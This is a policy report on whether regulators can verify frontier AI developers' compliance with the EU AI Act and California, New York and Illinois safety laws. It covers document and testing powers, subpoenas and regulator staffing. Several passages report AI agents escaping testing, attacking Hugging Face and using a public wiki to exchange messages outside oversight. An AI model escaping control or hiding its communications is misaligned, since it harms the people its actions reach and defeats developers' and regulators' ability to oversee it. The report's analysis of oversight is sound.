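# Whether regulators can verify that frontier AI developers meet legal safety requirements

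## What the laws require and what checking compliance would involve

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, answer scientific questions and work through long tasks with little supervision. For several years, their safety precautions were largely voluntary. The larger ones published policies on how they would test new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and what they would do if they found any. Between 2024 and 2026, the European Union, California, New York and Illinois wrote parts of that practice into law. Each law sets a legal safety floor, which is the minimum safety conduct or disclosure it requires of every developer it covers.

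To enforce such a floor, a regulator must find out whether a company has fallen below it. This is difficult with AI developers because they control access to their unreleased models, design many of the tests and choose which results to report. A regulator that only reads what a developer submits is relying on self-reporting, which is information about compliance that the developer produces, selects and submits or publishes. Verification means establishing whether a developer's conduct matches its duties from evidence that the developer does not wholly control. How strict those duties should be is a separate question, since a strict duty can be easier to verify than a lax one.

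### Which companies the laws cover

Coverage in the three states depends on two thresholds, one for computing power and one for revenue. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, came first. Its text, listed in AGORA's public archive of AI laws as *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training, including later fine-tuning, used more than 10²⁶ computing operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). Anyone who has trained such a model, or has started to, is a frontier developer. A frontier developer becomes a "large" one, with much heavier duties, if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

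The same two numbers appear in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of New York's law in December 2025 and an amended one in March 2026, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment replaced a definition of large developers based on computing power with California's revenue test. Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law that covers Anthropic and OpenAI, among others, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three statutes together as a de facto national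 standard, because developers run the same models nationwide.

The EU's AI Act has no revenue test. It places basic duties on every provider of a general-purpose model and further duties on providers of models with systemic risk, its category for the most capable ones. As adopted in 2024, the Act presumes that a model belongs in that category once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure, and the European Commission can also designate models below that threshold. The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, but the EU AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces them, could investigate and fine providers only from August 2026, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

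| Law | Who has the main safety duties | When they apply | Who receives the filings |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of models with systemic risk (presumed above 10²⁵ operations) | August 2, 2025 for new models; August 2, 2027 for models already on the market before then | EU AI Office |
| SB 53 (California) | Frontier developers (above 10²⁶ operations), chiefly those with revenue above $500 million | January 1, 2026 | Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) |
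| RAISE Act (New York) | As in California, for models developed, deployed or operating in the state | January 1, 2027 | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois | As in California | January 1, 2027 for registration and staff protection; January 1, 2028 for the safety framework and audit | Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |

At the start of December 2026, therefore, only the European and Californian duties bind anyone.

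The thresholds leave out some capable models. A well-financed laboratory with little revenue could train an enormous model and still avoid most of the state duties. A company with efficient methods could build a capable model using fewer than 10²⁶ operations. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) gives the example of the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose latest models at the time fell below that threshold even though US government testing had found them far easier to hijack than comparable American models. But a lower threshold would also cover relatively harmless models, a problem Michelle Lopes Maldonado describes in the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026).

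Coverage is also the first thing an authority has to verify. It can check revenue against accounts and tax filings, but computing power is documented mostly in the developer's own records, and outsiders can only estimate it. Apparently to address this problem, SB 53 directs California's Department of Technology to recommend updated definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, and to favor definitions that parties other than the developer can verify. New York and Illinois also created a public register, which SB 53 did not. Large frontier developers there must file a statement of who they are and who owns them, and the state publishes a list of those that have filed, so a rival or a journalist can at least see which developers are missing.

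### What a covered developer must do

The main duty under the state laws is to write, publish and follow a safety framework (a "frontier AI framework" in the statutes), in which a developer explains how it assesses and limits severe risks. SB 53 lists ten subjects that a large frontier developer's framework must address, and New York and Illinois copied the list. The subjects include the thresholds at which a model's abilities would count as dangerous, the precautions that then apply, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased models against theft, and the risks of using a model inside the company before anyone outside has seen it.

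All three statutes define a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or the model's escape from its developer's or user's control. These laws don't cover a chatbot that gives bad medical advice to thousands of people, one at a time, though other laws may.

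Besides the framework, a large frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model, summarizing its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It must also send the state a summary of its assessments of risk from internal use, normally every three months. Frontier developers of any size must report critical safety incidents, a category with a high threshold, and must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. California and Illinois also forbid retaliation against certain employees who report dangers or violations. The RAISE Act as amended has no equivalent section.

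Illinois went furthest toward independent checking. From 2028, it will require large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year to examine their compliance. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies this requirement as the main departure from the Californian and New York models.

European law imposes many of the same duties in more general terms. Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the models against cyberattack. Much of the detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that the Commission published in July 2025. Providers that sign its safety and security chapter commit to a safety framework and to sending the AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk. A provider that doesn't sign must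 show by other means that it complies with the Act. Safety frameworks are thus common to the American and European rules, and *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as further signs of a consensus around them.

### Three questions inside "compliance"

Complying with such a law can require up to three things of a developer: that its statements are true, that it follows its own framework, and that its conduct is safe enough. A developer can meet one of these requirements and fail another.

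Larkfield, an invented company, promises in its framework to run a two-week trial before each release. In the trial, biologists without weapons training try to plan the production of a dangerous pathogen with the model's help. If outside experts judge that more than 20 percent of the plans would work, Larkfield will hold the model back until it has added safeguards. The trial runs for the full two weeks, the experts judge that 15 percent of the plans would work, and Larkfield publishes that figure and releases the model. Larkfield has told the truth and kept its promise, but a reasonable expert might still think a 15 percent success rate appalling. Larkfield chose the 20 percent threshold itself, and California did not require anyone to approve it.

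If a competitor is about to release a rival product, Larkfield might cut the trial to three days and openly report doing so. It would then have broken its framework but reported truthfully, and the model might still be harmless. Larkfield could also follow its framework and still mislead the public. It might run the full trial, then publish a reassuring summary that omits a second trial, which went much worse and which the framework does not mention.

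The three state laws penalize developers for making untrue statements and for departing from their frameworks, but they set no maximum level of risk. Singer and Phillips-Robins note that SB 53 lets each company choose the standards and methods in its framework, then requires the company to follow them. SB 53 includes a legislative finding that collective safety depends partly on developers taking due care, but this finding imposes no duty, and the law does not penalize carelessness as such.

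European law comes closer to addressing whether safety is adequate, because it requires providers to act to mitigate systemic risk. In serious cases, the AI Office can ask a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. But the Act sets no numerical limit on acceptable risk, and the Code of Practice leaves signatories to define and justify their own criteria for accepting a risk. An official who wanted to show that Larkfield's 20 percent threshold was too high would have to win an argument about judgment, with few agreed standards to cite.

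California may move in the same direction. In November 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom proposed baseline safety standards for developers, mandatory third-party oversight and a state power to order an emergency shutdown (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*). If the Legislature adopted such standards, the state could judge developers against its own safety requirements. For now, a finding that a developer "complies with SB 53" means that it has told the truth and kept its promises, not that its models are safe.

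### "Trust but verify"

The thinking behind this arrangement can be traced to September 2024, when Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a more demanding bill that would, among other things, have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. He then asked a group of academics for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), appeared in June 2025 and set out eight principles under the motto "trust but verify." It endorsed no particular bill.

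The case for trust is that developers know most about their own models and that rules prescribing technical methods would soon be out of date, so Bommasani and colleagues favored policy that builds on what the industry already does well. But they also found systemic opacity in key areas and, drawing on the history of consumer products and energy, called for robust ways to check safety claims and risk assessments independently. They proposed doing this through published information, outside evaluators with legal protection for their work, protected whistleblowers and a system for reporting harmful events after release.

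*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026), a second report, published in November 2026 by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, applies the idea to SB 53 as enacted. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a government may entrench bad rules if it acts too early, or leave the public exposed if it waits. According to the report, SB 53 eases the dilemma by generating evidence. Companies design their own risk management and disclose the grounds for it, while government bodies gain the power to verify the companies' claims.

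How much of that power the statute grants is disputed. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025) argues that the Act offers no systematic way to verify compliance, and that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers' tips and the suspicions of the state's Attorney General. The Act's wording favors the critics on this point. It requires Cal OES to review developers' incident reports, but it doesn't require any official to check whether a company follows its published framework or to test the quarterly summaries of internal risk, and it gives no official the power to examine a model. The Attorney General has general investigative powers from other statutes, but SB 53 adds none. An earlier draft would have required outside audits for some systems, but the Legislature removed that provision before the final vote.

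The two positions are closer than they first look. Ziosi and colleagues treat SB 53 as a first step and write that California will need to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, who compares the three state laws in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), also treats SB 53 as a first step. He calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. Even if they are right, a law can produce a great deal of disclosure without giving anyone a way to tell whether it is honest.

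### What verification needs

Suppose instead that Larkfield cuts the trial to three days and reports that it ran for two weeks. Its documents would look the same as if the trial had run for two weeks. To catch the false report, an authority needs all five of the following: a duty precise enough to breach, evidence that would show the breach, legal access to that evidence, people able to interpret it, and a consequence for the breach.

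Precision comes first because a regulator can find a violation only if the framework promises something specific enough to break. Larkfield's three days of testing are a problem only because its framework specified a length of time. If the framework had promised "appropriate testing by qualified personnel," three days might have been enough. The state laws require a framework to cover certain subjects but say little about how specific it must be. SB 53 requires the developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject, while the RAISE Act requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them, which is a small but potentially useful difference. Since a developer faces a penalty for breaking its own promises, each exact promise adds to its legal exposure, and a cautious company lawyer will recommend vaguer ones.

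A developer in any of the three states may also revise its framework at any time, but must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material modification. An official looking into Larkfield's trial would therefore have to establish which version was in force on the day of the trial. For up to 30 days after a change, the version on the company's website may not be the one its staff are following.

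Regulators could narrow this gap by writing more exact rules, but their power to do so differs by state. The new office in New York may adopt regulations to implement the RAISE Act and may consider further reporting requirements. An earlier version of SB 53 would have given California's Attorney General the power to make rules. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* recounts that the final text dropped this power. The final text left the Department of Technology to make recommendations to the Legislature. If Californian frameworks turn out to be too vague to enforce, the remedy is probably another statute.

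Next, someone must have kept records. The evidence against Larkfield would be in ordinary records such as the log of when the biologists used the model, the outside experts' invoices, and managers' messages about the release date. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require a developer that blacks out parts of a published document to keep the full version for five years. Neither law contains a general duty to preserve the raw results of safety tests or the records behind a decision to release. Illinois requires summaries in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims." This will make summaries easier to compare, but it won't show whether their figures are true.

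The EU AI Office can legally demand documents and obtain access to a model for evaluation. The state statutes give their authorities no comparable express power, and what an attorney general can obtain under general law is a separate question. Access is also of little use without staff who can interpret what they receive. They would have to notice, for example, that a log covers only three days of a planned two-week trial, and know whether the shorter trial could have detected the danger the longer one was meant to detect. California and Illinois have assigned the job of receiving reports to emergency-management agencies and New York has assigned it to its financial regulator, none of which has a background in testing AI models.

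State penalties reach at most a few million dollars per violation, while EU penalties can reach a share of worldwide turnover. Whether such sums would deter a determined company depends on its incentives as much as on the law. The state statutes also have a plainer gap. All three forbid every frontier developer to make misleading statements about catastrophic risk and require every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents, but their civil penalties for these violations apply only to large frontier developers. If Larkfield had trained its model with investors' money and earned less than $500 million the year before, an official could prove that it had lied about the trial but could not fine it under these Acts.

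## Legal powers to obtain documents and test models

To expose Larkfield's three-day trial, an official would want to see the company's records of it and interview someone who was there. European law would let the official obtain the records and test the model, but would give no right to interview staff. California's Attorney General can demand the records and question staff under oath, but has no clear right to test the model.

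### What the AI Office can demand

Articles 90 to 93 of the AI Act set out the Commission's powers over general-purpose models, which it exercises mainly through the AI Office. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes these powers as escalating from requesting information to evaluating the model and finally to requiring changes.

Under Article 91, the Commission may ask any provider for the technical documents that the Act requires it to keep, and for any other information needed to assess its compliance, even if the Commission doesn't suspect a violation. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and warn of the fines for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. The provider's lawyers may send the answer, but the provider remains responsible for it. The AI Office could therefore ask Larkfield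 for the logs of its biology trial, but it would have to think to ask for them and rely on Larkfield's own staff to retrieve them.

Article 92 reduces that dependence by letting the Office evaluate the model itself, after consulting a board of member-state representatives. It may do this to check compliance, but only if the answers it obtained under Article 91 are insufficient. It may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk at EU level, without first requesting documents. The Commission can appoint independent experts to run the tests and can demand access through an API, the interface by which outside software uses a model, or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code."

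The words "further appropriate" in Article 92 may matter a good deal. A tester who uses the same interface as ordinary customers will often see the model refuse a dangerous request, which reveals little about what it could do without its safeguards. Article 92 seems broad enough to cover a version without safeguards, but it doesn't mention one, or training records or earlier versions, so a provider could dispute whether it covers any of these. An evaluation also measures the model only as it is on the day of the test. It might show that Larkfield's model is more dangerous than Larkfield reported, but the Office would still need the company's records to learn that it had cut short a trial six months earlier.

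If the Office finds a problem, Article 93 allows the Commission to require the provider to comply with its obligations, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can require risk reduction only if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. The Office may first open a "structured dialogue", in which the provider can offer commitments. The Commission can make these binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle an investigation without a formal finding that they broke the law. Such a settlement might make a model safer quite quickly, but the public would not learn whether the provider had been complying.

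The scientific panel is a group of independent experts who advise the Office. Under Article 90, it can issue a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk category. The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons. It allows the Commission to use its other powers but doesn't require it to. The panel can't demand anything from a provider directly, so it must persuade the Commission to ask for any information it needs.

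Providers can contest most of this, though mainly at the later stages. The Commission must tell them its exact grounds for a measure and, except in urgent cases, give them at least ten working days to respond before adopting it. Before imposing a fine, it must also share its preliminary findings and hear the provider. If it does impose one, the provider can ask the EU's courts to cancel or reduce it. A provider might also resist certain questions. In *Orkem*, a 1989 competition case, the Court of Justice held that the Commission may compel a company to provide facts and documents but not to admit an infringement. The same limit probably applies here, so the Office could ask Larkfield how many days the trial ran, but perhaps not whether Larkfield broke its framework.

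### No right to enter premises or question staff

The Commission has stronger powers over online platforms than over AI developers. Under the Digital Services Act, its officials can enter the premises of a very large platform, copy its records, seal rooms, and require employees to explain how its algorithms and data handling work. They can also interview anyone who agrees to talk. Articles 90 to 93 of the AI Act grant none of these powers. The AI Office can send Larkfield written requests and test its model, but it cannot enter the company's offices to ask the biologists what hours they worked.

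Relying on written requests leaves a serious gap in a regulator's powers when a company is hiding something, because the company has weeks to prepare one agreed account. Officials who arrive without warning can copy a log before anyone has time to alter it, and two employees questioned separately may give different accounts.

An inspection power would help less with AI developers than with many other businesses. EU officials have no authority to search an office in San Francisco, and most companies that train the largest models do their main research outside the EU. Inspectors in Dublin might find sales staff, lawyers and some engineers, but probably not the servers or the people who ran the test. The Commission's power over these companies comes mostly from their wish to sell in Europe, and it can use that power to demand documents or access wherever the documents are.

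The AI Office may also be able to gather evidence about a model indirectly, by supervising the product built on it. When one company makes both a model and the product that runs on it, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, the Office supervises the product too. For that task, the AI Act as adopted in 2024 gives it the powers of a national market surveillance authority, which include unannounced visits. Those powers are for checking compliance with the duties attached to the product, such as telling users that they are talking to a machine. If the Office used such a visit to collect evidence about Larkfield's biology trial, Larkfield would have good grounds for a challenge.

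### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. The letters were titled "Simple request for information." Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their safety duties under Article 55.

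Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, described the questions in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how developers protect their models, digitally and physically, against theft by people or by an AI. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor how models are used after release. Separately, it asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. Some of these companies had not published the required summary of their training data, and others had not replied to informal questions.

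The Commission has not named the companies that received the safety questions or said how many there were. Virkkunen confirmed only that they included some developers of the "most advanced" models. She said the Commission had not written to every provider because it had already been in close dialogue with some of them for months. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September that the requests had gone mainly to companies that were not yet in informal contact with the Office. The Commission did not say whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received a request, only that it was in close contact with both.

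The two companies whose agents caused the summer's incidents may well, then, have received no formal request. Starting with the companies that have been silent is a sensible use of a small staff. Christoph also notes that the Commission had promised more trust to signatories of the Code of Practice and warned non-signatories to expect more requests. But the Act's specific penalty for misleading answers applies to answers under Article 91, and a company that misleads the Office in an informal meeting does not obviously risk that penalty. The Office may therefore have the least legally dependable evidence about the companies it talks to most.

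Under EU competition law and the Digital Services Act, a company may leave a "simple" request for information unanswered, but it can be fined if it gives an incorrect or misleading answer. A binding decision requires the company to answer, and it can also be punished for failing to do so. Because a decision has legal force, the company can ask the EU's courts to annul it, whereas a simple request gives it little to challenge.

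Unlike competition law, Article 91 of the AI Act does not distinguish between simple requests and decisions, and Article 101, on fines, covers any failure to comply with a request. This is presumably why *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that refusing a request is punishable on its own. The Commission nevertheless seems to be following the gentler approach of competition law. According to Euractiv, it can respond to silence with a second request, and a company that ignores that one risks a fine.

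In all the questions that Virkkunen described, the Office asks developers to explain their own practices. The replies will be self-reports, even if giving a false one is now riskier. To verify them, the Office would have to request underlying records or test a model, and there is little sign that it had begun to do either in the first weeks. Cornelißen's chronology, which runs to mid-September, lists no evaluation under Article 92. It records that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had gained access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both. However, ENISA is separate from the AI Office, and the tests would not have required Article 92 if the developers agreed to them.

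Regnier sounded tougher on September 11, when he told reporters that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. The Commission could start slowly and still follow through. Christoph recalls that it opened formal proceedings against X, formerly Twitter, within months of gaining its powers over large platforms. It then opened proceedings against several others, but fined none of them in the first year.

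### Older models and unreleased models

The Office's powers are weaker for models that were on the EU market before August 2, 2025, because their providers have until August 2, 2027 to comply. Until then the Office can ask about such a model, but it would struggle to penalize a provider for missing a duty that isn't yet due. This exception applies to fewer models as developers replace their older ones. But it could last longer than it should, because the Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat a provider's later work on a model as part of the same model's lifecycle. A developer might argue that a heavily updated version of an old model keeps the old deadline.

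The Office's powers over models that nobody outside the company has used are less clear. Article 2 of the Act excludes "research, testing or development activity" on a model before it goes on the market. On a plain reading, the Office therefore has no power over an experimental model in a laboratory. But Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its sale or use, which seems difficult to do only after release. Stan reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but Article 92 doesn't say so explicitly, and no court has decided the point.

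The dispute has practical consequences. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026 were running on experimental models during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI acknowledged this in an August report, summarized in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If the exclusion in Article 2 covers such tests, some of a developer's most dangerous work is outside the Act until the model goes on sale. The Commission could answer that the exclusion was never meant to cover an experiment that escapes onto the public internet, or that the experimental model was a version of one already on the market. Cornelißen notes that OpenAI filed an incident report with the Commission about another episode, in which its agents used an Austrian wiki as a message board. By filing the report, OpenAI avoided a fight over whether the exclusion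 applied, without conceding the point.

### What the state statutes leave out

SB 53 does not give Cal OES or the Attorney General, who alone can sue for civil penalties, a new way to check the evidence behind a filing. If a quarterly summary from Larkfield seemed implausibly favorable, Cal OES could ask about it in writing, but SB 53 would not require Larkfield to produce the test results. The Act also does not give any official an express right to read unredacted versions of redacted documents.

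New York's new office could issue regulations requiring more detailed reports, but an agency normally cannot give itself a power to search or inspect that the Legislature did not grant. The office is part of the Department of Financial Services, which has long examined banks and insurers and can subpoena their records. It is uncertain whether the department could use the same powers on an AI developer that sells no financial product.

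Illinois will require developers to hire an auditor from 2028. The auditor will be able to see records that the Act gives state officials no express right to demand. This could be more useful than giving the state a power to demand records if it lacked the staff to use that power, provided that the auditor is independent and the state learns the auditor's findings.

### The attorney general's subpoena

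State attorneys general also have older investigative powers that don't depend on these statutes. California's Government Code lets heads of state departments investigate matters within their department's jurisdiction. As head of the Department of Justice, the Attorney General can use this power before any lawsuit to subpoena documents, send a company written questions, and summon witnesses to testify under oath. New York's and Illinois's attorneys general have comparable powers under their states' fraud and consumer-protection laws.

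The threshold for using the power is low. In *Brovelli v. Superior Court* (1961), the California Supreme Court required only that the agency may lawfully make the inquiry, that the demand be reasonably definite, and that the information be relevant. Following the US Supreme Court, it accepted that an agency may investigate simply because it "wants assurance" that nobody is breaking the law. An Attorney General could therefore subpoena the trial records to check whether Larkfield had followed its framework, even without a tip or an accident. In principle, this power fills much of the gap in SB 53.

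The Attorney General's subpoena power has two weaknesses in practice. First, if a company objects that a subpoena is too broad or covers privileged communications, the Attorney General must ask a court to order compliance, and the company is in contempt only if it defies that order. The European Commission, by contrast, can impose a fine itself. Second, the power developed as a way to obtain documents and testimony. It does not expressly entitle the state to run experiments on a model, although a court might order access once a lawsuit is under way.

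| Authority and legal basis | Demand documents | Test a model | Enter premises | Question staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office, AI Act Articles 91 to 93 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| European Commission, Digital Services Act (large platforms only) | Yes | Can demand access to algorithms and explanations of them | Yes, within the EU | Yes |
| Cal OES, SB 53 | No express power | No express power | No express power | No express power |
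| California Attorney General, general state law | Yes, by subpoena | No express power | No express power | Yes, under oath |

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has additional authority over OpenAI that he lacks over companies such as Google, because OpenAI is headed by a nonprofit foundation and he supervises charities. His office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) describes a year-and-a-half investigation into the company's restructuring. It ended with concessions that he said ensured OpenAI would put safety first and stay in California.

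### California's case against OpenAI

California Attorney General Bonta's dispute with OpenAI is the first substantial test of what a subpoena can obtain from a frontier developer. He announced a formal investigation into the Hugging Face break-in in September 2026 and served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on September 30. His department was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law, according to *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). His statement at the time, quoted in Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, made clear that he considered developers responsible for attacks "during model testing and development" as well as after release. General state law has no research exclusion like the AI Act's.

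Other attorneys general also pressed OpenAI about the same breach. Pennsylvania's joined a coalition that publicly demanded transparency, according to his office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. A public demand has no legal force unless someone backs it with a subpoena.

Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the business it controls, in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards from models during experiments, tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, and missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI assured the public of strict control and constant oversight while failing to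 follow its own internal policies. One of those policies was OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, which called for continuous monitoring that the company allegedly never put in place, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). Many of the state's allegations are made "on information and belief," and OpenAI has yet to answer them at trial.

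The central violation that SB 53 was written to punish is failing to follow a published framework, but the complaint's caption doesn't cite SB 53. It cites California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a Civil Code section that lets public officials act against a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights that a community shares. Headwaters Wire and Xinhua list the same two grounds, and not SB 53, in their reports on the suit. The state could still use a breach of SB 53 to support its claim, because the Unfair Competition Law treats a violation of almost any other statute as an "unlawful" practice.

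The older laws have tactical advantages over SB 53. SB 53 provides civil penalties for developers' violations but no order requiring a company to change how it tests. Bonta wants such an order, along with penalties for each violation and the surrender of profits. Under the older laws, he can also argue that OpenAI's tests endangered the public without showing that they posed a catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it. He can treat the company's reassurances as deceptive advertising whether or not they appeared in its framework.

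The complaint's most telling allegation for verification is that OpenAI recently admitted to the Attorney General's Office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports a further allegation that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. If both figures are right and count the same kind of event, investigators learned of about three times as many incidents as the public did. But "loss of control" could cover both a brief escape that harmed nobody and the attack on Hugging Face, so the two figures may not be comparable. A company might also have defensible reasons for publishing the serious cases first.

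Even the higher figure came from OpenAI. Bonta alleges that the company refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of, and that it answered his subpoenas with some public material, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Headwaters Wire quotes the complaint's allegation that OpenAI "failed to substantially comply" with the September subpoena. If these allegations are accurate, the state obtained an important admission but not the records needed to check it. The state sued less than seven weeks after serving the subpoena, without the full account it had requested. The lawsuit may produce more evidence than the subpoena did, because each side in a civil case can demand documents and question witnesses under a judge's supervision.

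OpenAI disputes this account. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that company spokesman Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge every major AI laboratory had identified. He described an "extensive and transparent effort" since July that included technical and independent reports and stronger safeguards, and said OpenAI had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to. The remarks Boone quotes do not address the figure of 80. Pusateri's statement about cooperation directly contradicts Bonta's charge of stonewalling, and a judge could settle that dispute fairly easily by comparing what the state asked for with what it received.

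### Federal preemption

The US Constitution allows Congress to override state law, and some in Congress have tried to do so for AI. In November 2025, California Attorney General Bonta and a coalition of 36 attorneys general opposed a proposal to add such an override to the annual defense bill (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025). Congress passed the bill without it. A comprehensive federal AI bill, supported by OpenAI and Anthropic, was still pending when Bonta sued OpenAI (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*, 2026).

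The effect on verification would depend on the wording. A narrow federal law might displace SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois statute but leave general consumer-protection and nuisance law alone. Bonta could then still subpoena OpenAI and pursue his case, but the states would no longer require developers to produce a framework, report incidents or, in Illinois, undergo an audit. Investigators would therefore have far fewer commitments to check developers' conduct against. A broader law that barred states from regulating AI development by any means could threaten the lawsuit as well. Unless Congress created new federal powers at the same time, oversight would then depend largely on general powers, such as those of the Federal Trade Commission, and on the safety commitments that developers made to the White House, which Duball describes as nonbinding. The commission was reportedly stepping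 up its own inquiry into OpenAI and other developers in the autumn.

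## Staff and technical expertise of the authorities

If California's Attorney General subpoenaed the log of Larkfield's biology trial, a lawyer in his department could see from the dates that the trial stopped after three days. But probably only someone who had run such trials would notice that the biologists never reached the harder steps, or that the company had tested a version of the model that refused most of their questions.

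An authority's capacity depends on its staff's mix of skills as well as their number. The authority needs people who can design and run tests on a model, people who can read training and security records, and lawyers who can take the findings to court. Few people can do more than one of these jobs.

Testers also need equipment. When a developer gives an authority access through an API, the developer's servers run the model, but the authority still has to build the test, such as a simulated company network for the model to attack. If the developer has published the model for anyone to download, the authority needs computers powerful enough to run it. It also needs secure rooms, partly because a biology test can produce instructions too dangerous to keep on an ordinary office laptop. Developers will also resist handing an unreleased model to an office that is easy to hack.

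Some of the evidence regulators review depends on providers' judgment. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, points out that providers decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that nothing requires them to disclose that these were choices. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them. Officials would still need enough experience to ask why a provider stopped testing when it did, and whether another week would have changed the result.

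### Counting the AI Office's staff

During 2026, officials and journalists put the AI Office's staff at 36, about 40, 71, more than 140 and about 165. The figures differ mainly because they cover different groups. Besides supervising general-purpose models, the Office promotes European AI companies, works with other governments and enforces rules on finished products. Two of its units do most of the supervising. One handles regulation and compliance, and the other, the safety unit, deals with how developers of the most advanced models manage risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control.

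The AI Office as a whole has grown steadily. In December 2024 it had around 85 staff, only around 30 of them working on the AI Act, according to *Getting serious about AI rules* by Axel Voss (2024), a German member of the European Parliament. By autumn 2025 it had more than 125, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, a figure the European Commission also gave on its website. In spring 2026 Commissioner Virkkunen told a Polish member of the Parliament that the Office employed more than 140 people, including over 40 in the safety unit. After revelations about Anthropic's Mythos model, the member had asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

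The figure of about 165, which the news site Forkast reported in August 2026, is the least certain. It equals the earlier count of 125 plus the roughly 40 posts the Commission was then advertising, so it may include people the Office had not yet hired. Forkast also dates the first formal information requests to August 29, five days later than Mätzler does.

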